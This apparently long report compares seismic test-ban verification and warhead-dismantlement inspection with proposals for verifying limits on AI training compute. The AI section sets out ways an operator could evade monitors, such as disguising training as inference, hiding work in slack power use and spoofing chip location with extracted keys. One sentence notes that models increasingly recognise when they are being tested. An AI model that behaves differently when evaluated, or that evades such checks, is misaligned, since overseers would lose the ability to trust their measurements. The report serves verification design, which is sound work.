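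Recordings of past explosions at old test sites can serve as templates for detecting new ones there. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report by two experts at an American weapons laboratory, who thought that with these templates the treaty's stations might detect an explosion of a few tons or less. A government could avoid this by testing somewhere else. *Tried and tested* (Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues, 2025) overstates the network's ability in claiming that it can detect "even the smallest" nuclear-related events.

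Liang notes that national and international networks outside the treaty also lower the detection threshold in some places, including around former test sites. These networks provide separate estimates too, as the US Geological Survey did for the magnitude of the 2017 North Korean test. How much they add depends on where they have stations and which of them share their data.

### One weak signal near Lop Nur

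On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. China called the accusation groundless. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020.

On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time as 09:18 GMT and the magnitude as 2.75. Floyd then reported that the network had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, and that these data alone could not show what had caused them. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd had not mentioned the events earlier. A likely explanation is that only one station, in Kazakhstan, recorded the signal well, and the data centre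 needs three to accept an event. Kitov confirms that the reviewed bulletin lists only one event in the region that day, which was much larger and happened more than an hour later. Someone probably had to know the exact time to find the small signal, as with the Alaskan recording of Rainier in 1957.

Yeaw said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Ben Dando of NORSAR disagreed. He accepted that the ratio between different wave types was consistent with an explosion, but earthquakes can produce similar ratios, and the signal was weak. Liang quotes NORSAR's conclusion that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes a preliminary observation by Steven Gibbons, another seismologist. He noticed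 a signal from a similar direction about ten seconds before the one that American officials had labelled an explosion. This fits the CTBTO's report of two events better than Yeaw's description of a single explosion.

Larger events give seismologists better data to work with. On 27 February 2022, stations recorded an event of magnitude 4.8 close to the test site. At the same distance, an event of that size produces a signal more than 100 times as strong as one of magnitude 2.75. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) compared the event's waveforms with those of past events and found that they resembled those of earthquakes more than those of nuclear tests.

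Kitov also searched for small events from 21 to 23 June 2020, using 76 templates and not relying on the time Yeaw had given. His program found 30, including 12 on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, compared with about 11 if they had been spread evenly through the day, and he suspects that most came from mining and other industry. The search shows how many ordinary sources there are in the region, but it cannot rule out a test. No analyst had reviewed the 30 events. The search could also have missed a weak explosion between the templates' source points, which were roughly 150 kilometres apart, because a template recorded at a nearby station may work only for events within several kilometres of its source.

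### How large a test would fit the signal?

For a well-coupled explosion of magnitude 2.75, the hard-rock formula gives a yield of about 5 tons. Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes. If China muffled, or decoupled, the explosion, the true yield could have been much larger. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies estimate that decoupling in hard rock would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, compared with 70 in salt. China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so an apparent yield of 5 tons would mean a true yield of 100 to 200 tons. Applying the same factors to the signal's amplitude instead, as seismologists often do, gives about 300 to 700 tons. The signal is therefore compatible with either a militarily useful test or a small earthquake.

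According to the same study, tests below 100 tons could help a country check a weapon's safety or develop simple low-yield devices, and tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help it improve its weapon designs. But hiding a test of that larger size is difficult. Kitov estimates that concealing 1 kiloton would require a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and warns that gas could leak through cracks in hard rock. A tunnel is easier to dig, but chemical explosions in long, narrow cavities suggest that it would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of only 5 to 10. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found no sign of a test on the alleged date.

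The United States is still collecting data on this problem. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). The explosion, in a tunnel, imitated a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

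### Where governments have to judge

Yeaw and Dando agreed on what the waves looked like but disagreed about how much one station's recording could prove. Governments also consider more than the seismic evidence. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published by the German foreign policy institute SWP, calls that evidence inconclusive but advises Germany to take a violation seriously, partly because Beijing has not given a convincing explanation. China says that Washington wants a pretext to resume its own tests, which President Trump had announced in October 2025. American officials may also have secret intelligence that supports their case, but other governments cannot check it, just as they could not check the American yield estimates of the 1980s.

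There is also a legal disagreement about what the treaty bans. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis says in OPB's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests. Here’s what that* (2026) that the treaty does not define an explosion, and that China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions. Liang writes that all the negotiating parties understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Seismometers could not verify compliance with that standard, since such a reaction can release too little energy for a distant station to detect.

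The treaty provides for consultations and inspections in such disputes only once it is in force. It still needs nine ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Osugi suggests that China could also have given advance notice of large chemical explosions, as the treaty encourages, but that provision covers only blasts of 300 tonnes or more, about sixty times the apparent size of this event.

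Even an inspection team would have had trouble locating the events. The CTBTO's approximate positions for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, which is far for a search limited to 1,000 square kilometres, and NORSAR cautioned that the data did not give a precise location. Inspectors would have needed recordings from closer stations to know where to look, and the closest ones are in China.

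## The attempt to repeat the model for nuclear disarmament

Nobody can tell from a distance whether a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead, whereas a seismometer in Norway can record an explosion in Kazakhstan. Inspectors would have to enter some of the government's most secret buildings and check an object that is itself secret. Several governments and researchers have tried to prepare for such inspections before any treaty requires them, and some have proposed a new expert body modelled on the Group of Scientific Experts.

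Secrecy is partly a legal duty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers may not help other members make nuclear weapons, and those members may not accept such help. If an inspector from a non-nuclear state learned how a warhead was built, both that state and the country that owned the warhead could be in breach.

### A practice inspection by Britain and Norway

According to Hoibraten (2011), the United Kingdom and Norway were the first pair of nuclear and non-nuclear states to work together on verifying warhead dismantlement. They began with what they considered the easiest task, checking the dismantlement of one warhead out of many. NORSAR took part, and *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (Mykkeltveit, 2012) describes the project in the same technical report series that covers NORSAR's seismic work.

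The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* describes two visits in an exercise by the UK and Norway. The countries swapped roles, so Norwegians played the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons the inspectors from a non-nuclear state. This let them rehearse the arguments over access without exposing a real weapon. In December 2008 the teams negotiated what the inspectors could check and toured the facilities. In June 2009 the inspectors followed the dismantlement of a notional warhead. The two countries held another exercise in 2010 and discussed the lessons with other countries at a UK-Norway Initiative workshop in 2011.

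The exercises tested managed access, a set of procedures for letting inspectors into a sensitive site while hiding what they must not see. For example, the host may escort the inspectors along a fixed route and cover some of the equipment. The inspectors then have to decide whether they have still seen enough.

### How an information barrier works

Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a radiation detector can show whether a closed container holds any. But the full measurement could also reveal details of a weapon's composition and design. An information barrier processes the detector's data out of sight and shows only whether the object passed an agreed test, for instance with a green or red light.

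Suppose the two sides agree that an object passes if it contains plutonium and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material. Two warheads with ratios of 0.05 and 0.08 would both produce a green light, and the inspectors would learn only that each ratio was below 0.1. The sides have to fix this limit in advance, because if the inspectors could change it and measure again, each result could halve the range of possible ratios. Ten results could narrow the range about a thousandfold.

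The host must be sure the device does not store or leak the hidden measurement. The inspectors must be sure the host has not rigged it to show green for any object, and they can't check this by looking at the data. The two sides can design the device together and test it on known objects, including some that should fail. They can also build several copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. If the host had rigged two of ten copies, inspectors who took five apart would have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one.

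A green light does not prove that the object is a warhead, because a lump of weapons-grade plutonium in a box would also pass the test above. Inspectors therefore need seals and records that trace the object back to a deployed weapon. Measuring a declared warhead also cannot show whether the state has hidden others.

In 2015, Britain and Norway were still working on managed access and information barriers, and also on confidence in the verification process, according to *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015). The two countries also joined Sweden and the United States in a larger simulation, whose participants found that inspectors needed detailed procedures in advance. They also found that most of the sensitive information concerned the site's security and safety rather than how to build a weapon, so it might not matter much whether the inspectors came from a nuclear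 or a non-nuclear state.

Another forum, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), includes countries with and without nuclear weapons. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concluded that existing ideas should make multilateral monitoring of dismantlement possible, although tough challenges remained. A walkthrough can show whether the steps of an inspection fit together, but not whether the instruments would work on real warheads.

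### Dahlman's proposal for a network

In 2013 Dahlman, the Group's former chairman, proposed an International Scientific Network to study how science could support nuclear disarmament. It would be open to scientists and institutions in every country. Each of its nodes would cover one scientific field or application. One or two experts would co-ordinate each node, and a small secretariat would link them. The members would hold workshops, carry out studies and look for useful tools without assuming what future agreements would contain.

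Dahlman was drawing partly on a more recent project, in which the test-ban treaty organisation's staff invited scientists in 2008 to assess its monitoring system and suggest improvements. The following year, more than 600 people from 100 countries attended a conference in Vienna on the results of over 200 studies. Few of the scientists had done their research solely for the treaty, but much of it proved useful. Dahlman concluded that a large body of knowledge outside governments could also serve disarmament.

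He suggested a network because no single political forum was responsible for eliminating nuclear weapons. But a network would lack the Group's formal link to the Conference on Disarmament, which he credits with making it easier for governments to commit experts and pay for stations and tests. He also writes that meetings and publications alone cannot achieve substantial progress. An open network could study radiation detectors, but testing them on a warhead would require a government's permission.

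### VERTIC's consultations

The London research group VERTIC explored the idea of a government-backed body closer to the original Group. With Norwegian funding, it held consultations in Austria, South Africa, Japan and Brazil in 2017, and VERTIC (2017) reports that 63 delegates took part. VERTIC's interim report lists 15 points of agreement from the first two meetings. The 33 participants in those meetings came from 11 countries and spoke for themselves, so their agreement did not commit any government.

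They wanted the mandate to come from the UN General Assembly, where every state has a seat whether or not it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Treaty members could then justify taking part by their duty to pursue disarmament, and other states by their UN membership. The wording was also meant to suit governments that wanted to abolish nuclear weapons at once and those that preferred to go step by step.

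Scientists and technical experts from nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states would form the core of the group, and diplomats and lawyers would meet with them periodically. The scope could be broad and open-ended, but it would need clear technical limits. Someone would first have to define nuclear disarmament verification, in particular which stages of disarmament it would cover.

These wishes are hard to combine because a mandate vague enough for every government to accept gives scientists little guidance on what to build and test. The original Group's task was much more specific. VERTIC's *Verification Matters no 13* (2017) still argued that a new group could produce an initial set of verification arrangements that governments might accept. The participants left its exact mandate, composition and activities for further discussion.

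### Two UN expert groups

In December 2016 the General Assembly asked for a temporary group of up to 25 government experts to study the role of verification in disarmament. The group met for three weeks in 2018 and 2019 and decided by consensus. Its final report, the UN General Assembly's *Group of Governmental Experts to consider the role of verification* (2019), records that some experts cited the seismic Group as a precedent. They thought the seismic Group had built mutual confidence in its methods long before treaty negotiations began.

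Brazil's expert, Marcelo Câmara, proposed a permanent group of scientific and technical experts within the Conference on Disarmament. The experts did not agree on this and recommended only that states consider their report and further work on the subject. The Assembly then asked for another temporary group and told it to explicitly consider the concept of a scientific group.

The experts in this second round met for four weeks between February 2022 and May 2023. The UN General Assembly's *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023) sets out their disagreement over a scientific group. Supporters argued that such a group would preserve existing knowledge, find gaps in it and let more states take part. Opponents replied that each treaty needs its own verification mechanism, so the work was premature without a treaty. They also argued that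 experts without access to classified details of weapon design could not contribute meaningfully. Some experts refused to discuss practical arrangements because their mandate covered only the concept.

Even supporters disagreed about where the group should belong. Some wanted it under the Conference on Disarmament, as in 1976. Others pointed out that the Conference had not fulfilled its negotiating mandate for more than two decades and that many states were not members. Some preferred Vienna because technical organisations are based there, while others thought the group could move between UN cities. The final report made no recommendation for or against a scientific group.

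The two UN groups differed from the group they were discussing. About four-fifths of the countries in the second round sent diplomats or foreign ministry officials rather than scientists. In five years the UN experts met for seven weeks, about as long as the seismic Group met in two or three years. They could compare national positions, but they had no shared equipment to build or data to analyse.

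### From consensus to a vote

Brazil and Norway kept working on the proposal. At a consultation described in *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, by the Vienna disarmament research centre VCDNP, they said they were gathering views for a 2024 resolution that would create the group. The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024, *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, was more cautious. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on establishing a group, as the European Leadership Network's *The politics of nuclear disarmament verification* (2024) explains. The vote was 164 to 1, with one abstention.

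Switzerland suggested a group of 20 to 25 experts, including some from every category of nuclear-armed state, that would meet mostly in Geneva for a week at a time. Russia objected that the UN experts had never agreed that it was worth developing verification tools for future negotiators.

The Assembly established the group at its 2025 session, in a resolution that UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists as 80/53. It also invited the Conference on Disarmament to reflect on the group's eventual report, which gives the Conference a role but no veto. Research also continues outside the group. An expert panel at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is due to present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026, according to the institute's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026).

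Câmara's proposal passed by majority vote after more than six years, whereas Sweden's 1976 proposal had passed by consensus in three months. A vote can create a group over a government's objections, but it cannot make that government send experts or open its facilities. A group can still work if a government joins late, as the Soviet Union did with the seismic Group. But a few seismic stations outside a country can record its tests, whereas a warhead group without nuclear-armed states would have no real warheads to inspect.

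### Why warheads are harder than earthquakes

Seismologists knew what to look for because the core obligation of a test ban was simple and widely known before negotiations began. It is not yet known what a future disarmament treaty will require. Supporters of the new group listed eight possible areas of work, from declarations of weapons to checks that a disarmed state had not kept any nuclear material. The UN experts could not agree whether verification should cover missiles and other delivery vehicles.

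Seismologists could practise on earthquakes, but warheads have no natural equivalent, so someone has to stage every trial. Exercises with mock weapons can test procedures, but only a nuclear-armed state can supply a real warhead. In this respect the American-Soviet experiment of 1988 is a closer precedent than the Group's data exchanges, because each government let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions.

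Secrecy limits how far outsiders can check the results. Governments with the seismic waveforms could repeat the data centres' analysis, but an information barrier is designed to withhold the measurement, which prevents a similar check. Governments that did not take part in an inspection would have to trust the device and the people who used it.

Governments at the UN took so long to create a scientific group mainly because some of them did not want the work to start. The difficulties described above would slow any such group, but they do not explain the delay in creating one. Britain and Norway were both willing, and they began joint work without a treaty or a UN mandate.

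### Tools without a treaty

In January 2018 diplomats and experts discussed the same objection at Wilton Park, a British government conference centre. *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018), the conference report, describes it as a "chicken and egg dilemma" about whether verification tools are useful when nobody is negotiating a treaty. A treaty determines what inspectors must check, so tools built earlier may be the wrong ones.

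Most participants thought the work should start anyway, because it would take decades and negotiators would eventually need it. Some added that politicians may rule out the access that verification needs if they settle the terms before research has shown what is feasible. But participants also accepted that technical work can make only limited progress without negotiations.

Participants drew a warning from the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no verification system. The body that tried to add one had too broad a mandate and became overloaded. They therefore advised the UN experts to pick a manageable part of the problem, as Britain and Norway did by starting with one warhead.

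Experience with the test-ban treaty only partly supports the case for starting early. The Group's work gave negotiators a seismic network they could adopt, but participants at Wilton Park noted that science and politics were much harder to separate in on-site inspections. The Group had not prepared the inspection provisions, which are the part of the treaty that most resembles warhead dismantlement. Early work is therefore safest on tools that many treaties could use, such as seals, information barriers and managed access. The number and location of inspections will depend on the treaty.

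Governments may also use unfinished research as a reason not to disarm, a danger Mexico raised in 1976. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) called effective verification measures "an important precondition" for meeting the Non-Proliferation Treaty's disarmament goals. When Norway and Brazil promoted the new group, they said that work on verification was neither a substitute for disarmament nor a prerequisite for it. The UN experts also agreed in 2023 that it was not a prerequisite. This wording makes delay harder to justify, but it does not oblige any government to negotiate.

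Preparation can also preserve skills that would otherwise disappear between negotiations. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* recommends that states pass on the experience of past talks and train new negotiators through workshops and simulations.

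## What a joint test of AI verification could measure

Monitoring AI development resembles seismology in that large data centres are very hard to hide, because they need so much equipment and electricity. It also resembles warhead inspection, because what the chips are calculating is often a commercial or military secret. No treaty limits AI development yet, so a test of verification methods has to start from an imagined one.

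In Daley's deliberately demanding example, the United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above an agreed number of operations, and let the other monitor it. Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, or weights. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer customers' questions. The agreement would leave inference unrestricted, but most chips that can do inference can also do training.

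Inspectors would then face problems like the seismologists'. They would have to find the chips, work out how large a training run they could miss, and tell training from inference even when an operator disguised the training. They would also have to check both that declarations were true and that the declared activity was allowed, because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, an honest declaration can still describe something the rules forbid.

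### Counting and locating chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A developer can spread a training run over many small sites, which are hard to find, but the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of these chips. Scher and Thiergart wrote their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

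States give the International Atomic Energy Agency an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility, and inspectors compare the list with what they find. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) suggests similar lists of chips and other hardware, but rates their feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand them.

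Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips on such a list instead of every one. If 1 per cent of the listed chips were missing or dummies, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But sampling cannot reveal chips that the owner never listed. To find those, inspectors would need factory and shipping records, and perhaps intelligence.

Chips could also report their location remotely. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. An operator can only delay a reply, so a chip cannot seem closer than it is. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another device and leave that device at the declared location.

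MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in 2026, says that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres almost immediately. Locating them remotely would first require chips that a well-equipped government could not tamper with.

### From missing chips to a hidden training run

How much could an operator do with chips that the inspectors failed to count? Suppose that the world has a million advanced chips and that 1 per cent, or 10,000, go uncounted. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the operator manages to use 40 per cent of that capacity. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the uncounted chips could perform:

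10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

The table repeats the calculation for other errors.

| Share of chips uncounted | Number of chips | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^24 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 6% | 60,000 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 days | 48 days |

The last row uses a 6 per cent error, which Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider achievable in audits of AI companies, even if the companies were under strong pressure to cheat. Their figure is for misreported use of known chips, not missing chips, but the hidden capacity would be the same.

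For comparison, the chief science officer of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published data on the company's training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The pseudonymous commentator backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes the later stages of training and that many of the models used considerably less. According to a reply to the comment, the company's largest models may have used more.

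A 1 per cent error would therefore be serious. The 10,000 uncounted chips would take more than nine months to complete a run of 10^26 operations, which would give inspectors some time to find them, but a run a third of that size would take only about three months. To rule out a run of even 10^25 operations in 90 days, inspectors could miss no more than about 3,200 chips, or 0.3 per cent.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If the world had ten million chips, the same percentage error would hide ten times as much computing. Scattered chips would also work less efficiently than chips in one building. But *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, pessimistically assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency.

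### Why better algorithms weaken the measure

Training compute is useful to inspectors because it leaves physical traces, but an agreement would presumably aim to limit what AI models can do. As developers find better algorithms, they need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Suppose the compute needed falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year, and the 10,000 uncounted chips could train it in a little over three months. A year later they could do it in about a month. The hidden chips would become far more dangerous even though the inspectors' count was as accurate as before.

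Seismologists had a similar problem when they converted magnitude to yield, since they needed a different formula for each type of rock. But the rock at a test site didn't change, so a correct formula remained correct. The parties to an AI agreement would have to revise its limit repeatedly, and the information they would need is among the developers' most closely guarded secrets.

Anthropic has already changed its advice for this reason. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that the company supported a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation in California, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much recent progress had come from algorithms and that the higher threshold could miss some capable models. He expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more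 of the algorithm research.

Developers can also improve results after training. Daley points out that some models become more capable when they do more computing on each question. A limit on training alone would not cover this.

Other measures have weaknesses too. Kaplan discusses a proposal to base limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. This accounts for better algorithms but leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Inspectors could instead test finished models for unexplained gains in ability. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that researchers cannot yet predict well how capable a given amount of computing should make a model. A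 surprising result could justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

### Inspecting data centres

On-site inspection is the method closest to being ready. With existing technology, inspectors could count chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest proposed audits, which would combine short-notice visits with destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous checks for deception, are not yet feasible.

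For undeclared sites, MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines satellite monitoring with a right to request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. This is only a proposal, and the long argument over inspections in the test-ban negotiations suggests that governments would resist it.

Some companies may accept outside observers before any government requires it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let evaluators from several organisations work on its premises, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor how Anthropic divides its computing among different activities. However, a company can withdraw such an invitation, and the evaluators it invites would not satisfy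 a rival government.

The cables in a data centre give a visitor some indication of what the chips are calculating, which can't be seen directly. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions in text sends and receives very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. The groups could still serve customers but would be inefficient at training a large model together. This would probably require only small changes to existing equipment. However, developers are finding ways to train with less communication between sites, which would make the limit less effective.

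### Checking declared workloads

A chip's power use changes with the kind of work it does. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single H200, an AI chip made by Nvidia. When operators were not hiding anything, their method told training, inference and non-AI computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that had not been part of its own training data. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the chip updates the model's weights. The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference and recorded another 680 power traces.

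Even a small error rate would produce many false alarms in a large monitoring system. Suppose that inspectors monitored a million chips in groups of 1,000, checked each group once a day, and mistook inference for training 3 per cent of the time. If every group ran only inference, there would be 30 false alarms a day, or about 11,000 a year. Seismologists expected a global network to detect a similar number of natural events each year. Repeated measurements would help if the errors were random, but not if some legitimate program always looked like training.

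Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a whole data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a way to search the combined power signal for the regular rhythm of a large training run, but tests it only on artificial data because real recordings were unavailable. For single chips, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of H200 recordings in which training episodes are hidden within declared inference.

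An operator also has some control over how much energy each operation takes. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists the number formats, the clock speed and the chip's idle states among the things that an inspector with only a power meter cannot see. If a declared job could plausibly use anything from 80 to 100 kilowatt-hours, an operator who completed it with 80 could use the other 20 for undeclared work without causing an unusual meter reading. The reading would not even confirm that the declared job had run.

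Inspectors could check that by repeating part of the work. The operator would keep records of inputs and outputs. The inspectors would choose some records at random and run the same calculations on a computer that both sides trust. If one record in 1,000 were false, checking 3,000 random records would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

One objection to this method was that AI chips round numbers and do many sums in parallel, so results might differ slightly even when the operator is honest. An operator could then blame a mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that results match exactly if the inspectors know a few settings, including how many requests the system processed together. Any remaining difference then counts as a failure. The operator has to record only one extra number for each pass through the model.

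Repeating the declared work does not reveal work that the operator left out of the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint and a time for all data entering or leaving a cluster of chips. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, but inspectors cannot read the data from it. Later the operator would have to show that the declared work accounts for all the recorded traffic. The British engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot, on a rack of H200s, that combines network taps with repeated calculations.

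In principle, mathematical proofs could replace the trusted computer. An operator can prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) that a full proof takes hundreds of seconds for one answer from a model with billions of weights. Their own method needs less computation and checks a random sample of the intermediate results. They tried it on an image classifier and on a language model with 7 billion weights, and the obvious ways of faking the results failed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each step of training and combine the proofs into one certificate. It recommends starting with small adjustments to an existing model, which are much easier to prove than training a large model from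 scratch.

In 2025 Harack and colleagues concluded that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Their design needs special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a secure computing facility that both sides have checked. The experiments of 2026 have made several parts of a verification system more credible, but most involved one chip or one small model.

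Defining a forbidden activity may be as difficult as measuring it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to separate work that makes AI more capable from safety research and services for customers. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count too much work as restricted than too little. That is reasonable when a mistake only uses up part of a company's allowance, but under a treaty the same mistake could lead to an accusation of cheating.

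### Hardware that reports its own use

The newest AI chips offer confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of the chip and lets outsiders check which program is running. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. None of them saw the others' data. All three wanted the demonstration to work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that today's chips could keep such secrets from every government.

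A stronger design puts a second, secure processor next to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. Its enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The UN board found that experts disagreed widely. Optimists expected large-scale production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought hardware secure enough for rival governments was impossible.

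*If you can't trust then verify* suggests a way to avoid sharing a processor. Optical splitters would copy the signals entering and leaving a building, and each side would process its copy on its own computers. The scheme is at an early stage. Building a few prototypes and paying experts from other countries to try to break into them would do more to settle the disagreement than further estimates.

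### How much would the checks reveal?

Every method also risks revealing more than inspectors need to know. Weekly totals of chip use could show how often a developer starts new experiments, and interruptions could show how reliable its chips are. The other side could store the data and analyse them years later with better AI. Reporting only whether the total was below the limit would reveal much less. An information barrier shows only a green or red light for the same reason.

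Daley cites recent research that measured how much information leaked in six verification tasks and found ways to reduce the leakage. He cautions that the tasks were narrowly defined and that the results do not show how much a complete inspection system would reveal to a hostile government. The research suggests, though, that a test can measure leakage as well as detection. He wants the inspected side to be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

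An AI system could act as a go-between. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor runs in a protected part of a computer, examines one side's private material and answers a limited number of questions from the other. If each answer is true or false, 50 questions can reveal at most 50 bits, though a clever questioner might still learn something valuable. Both sides would also have to trust the auditor's judgement.

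### A first joint exercise

Ordinary AI work could serve as test data, as earthquakes did for the Group. Three countries could each provide a cluster of 100 chips in a civilian building. One cluster might run a publicly available model that answers made-up questions, while another trains a small model on public text or calculates a weather forecast. None of this work would be secret or dangerous, so the organisers could publish the complete record afterwards.

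The exercise would need four separate groups. The hosts would run the clusters, and referees would draw up a secret random schedule. At least two teams of inspectors from different countries would analyse the same data independently. A fourth group would try to hide training runs, using methods like those Gargiulo and Kulp tested. Lucid Computing, an American start-up, already has a testbed with some of these features. According to Amodo, a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan there and publishes the results, including failures.

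With three clusters and six-hour sessions around the clock, the exercise would produce 420 sessions in five weeks. In 300 of them, the hosts would do only what they had declared. The other 120 would contain hidden training runs that used 1, 3, 10 or 30 per cent of the cluster's computing, with 30 sessions for each size. If inspectors found all 30 runs of a given size, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that the method finds at least 90 per cent of such runs. If inspectors missed one, the minimum detection rate at the same confidence level would fall to about 85 per cent.

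The smallest size that passed would be the method's detection threshold, comparable to the magnitude at which the third global test found 90 per cent of events. If the threshold were 3 per cent and held for a million chips, a government could still hide about 9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Further tests would be needed to check whether a result from 100 chips holds for a million, because large clusters may behave differently.

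The organisers would have to define failure in advance. The limits in this table are illustrative, since governments would have to decide how much error to accept.

| What to measure | How | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chips | Referees secretly remove up to five chips from a cluster or replace them with dummies | The inspectors' count is wrong |
| Hidden training | 30 sessions for each size of run | Inspectors miss any run that uses 10% or more of the computing |
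| False alarms | 300 honest sessions | More than three alarms |
| Agreement | Two teams analyse the same data | They disagree about more than 5% of sessions |
| Leakage | A separate team tries to guess the hosts' secrets from the inspectors' data | It does clearly better than chance |
| Speed | Time from the start of a hidden run to the alarm | More than a day |

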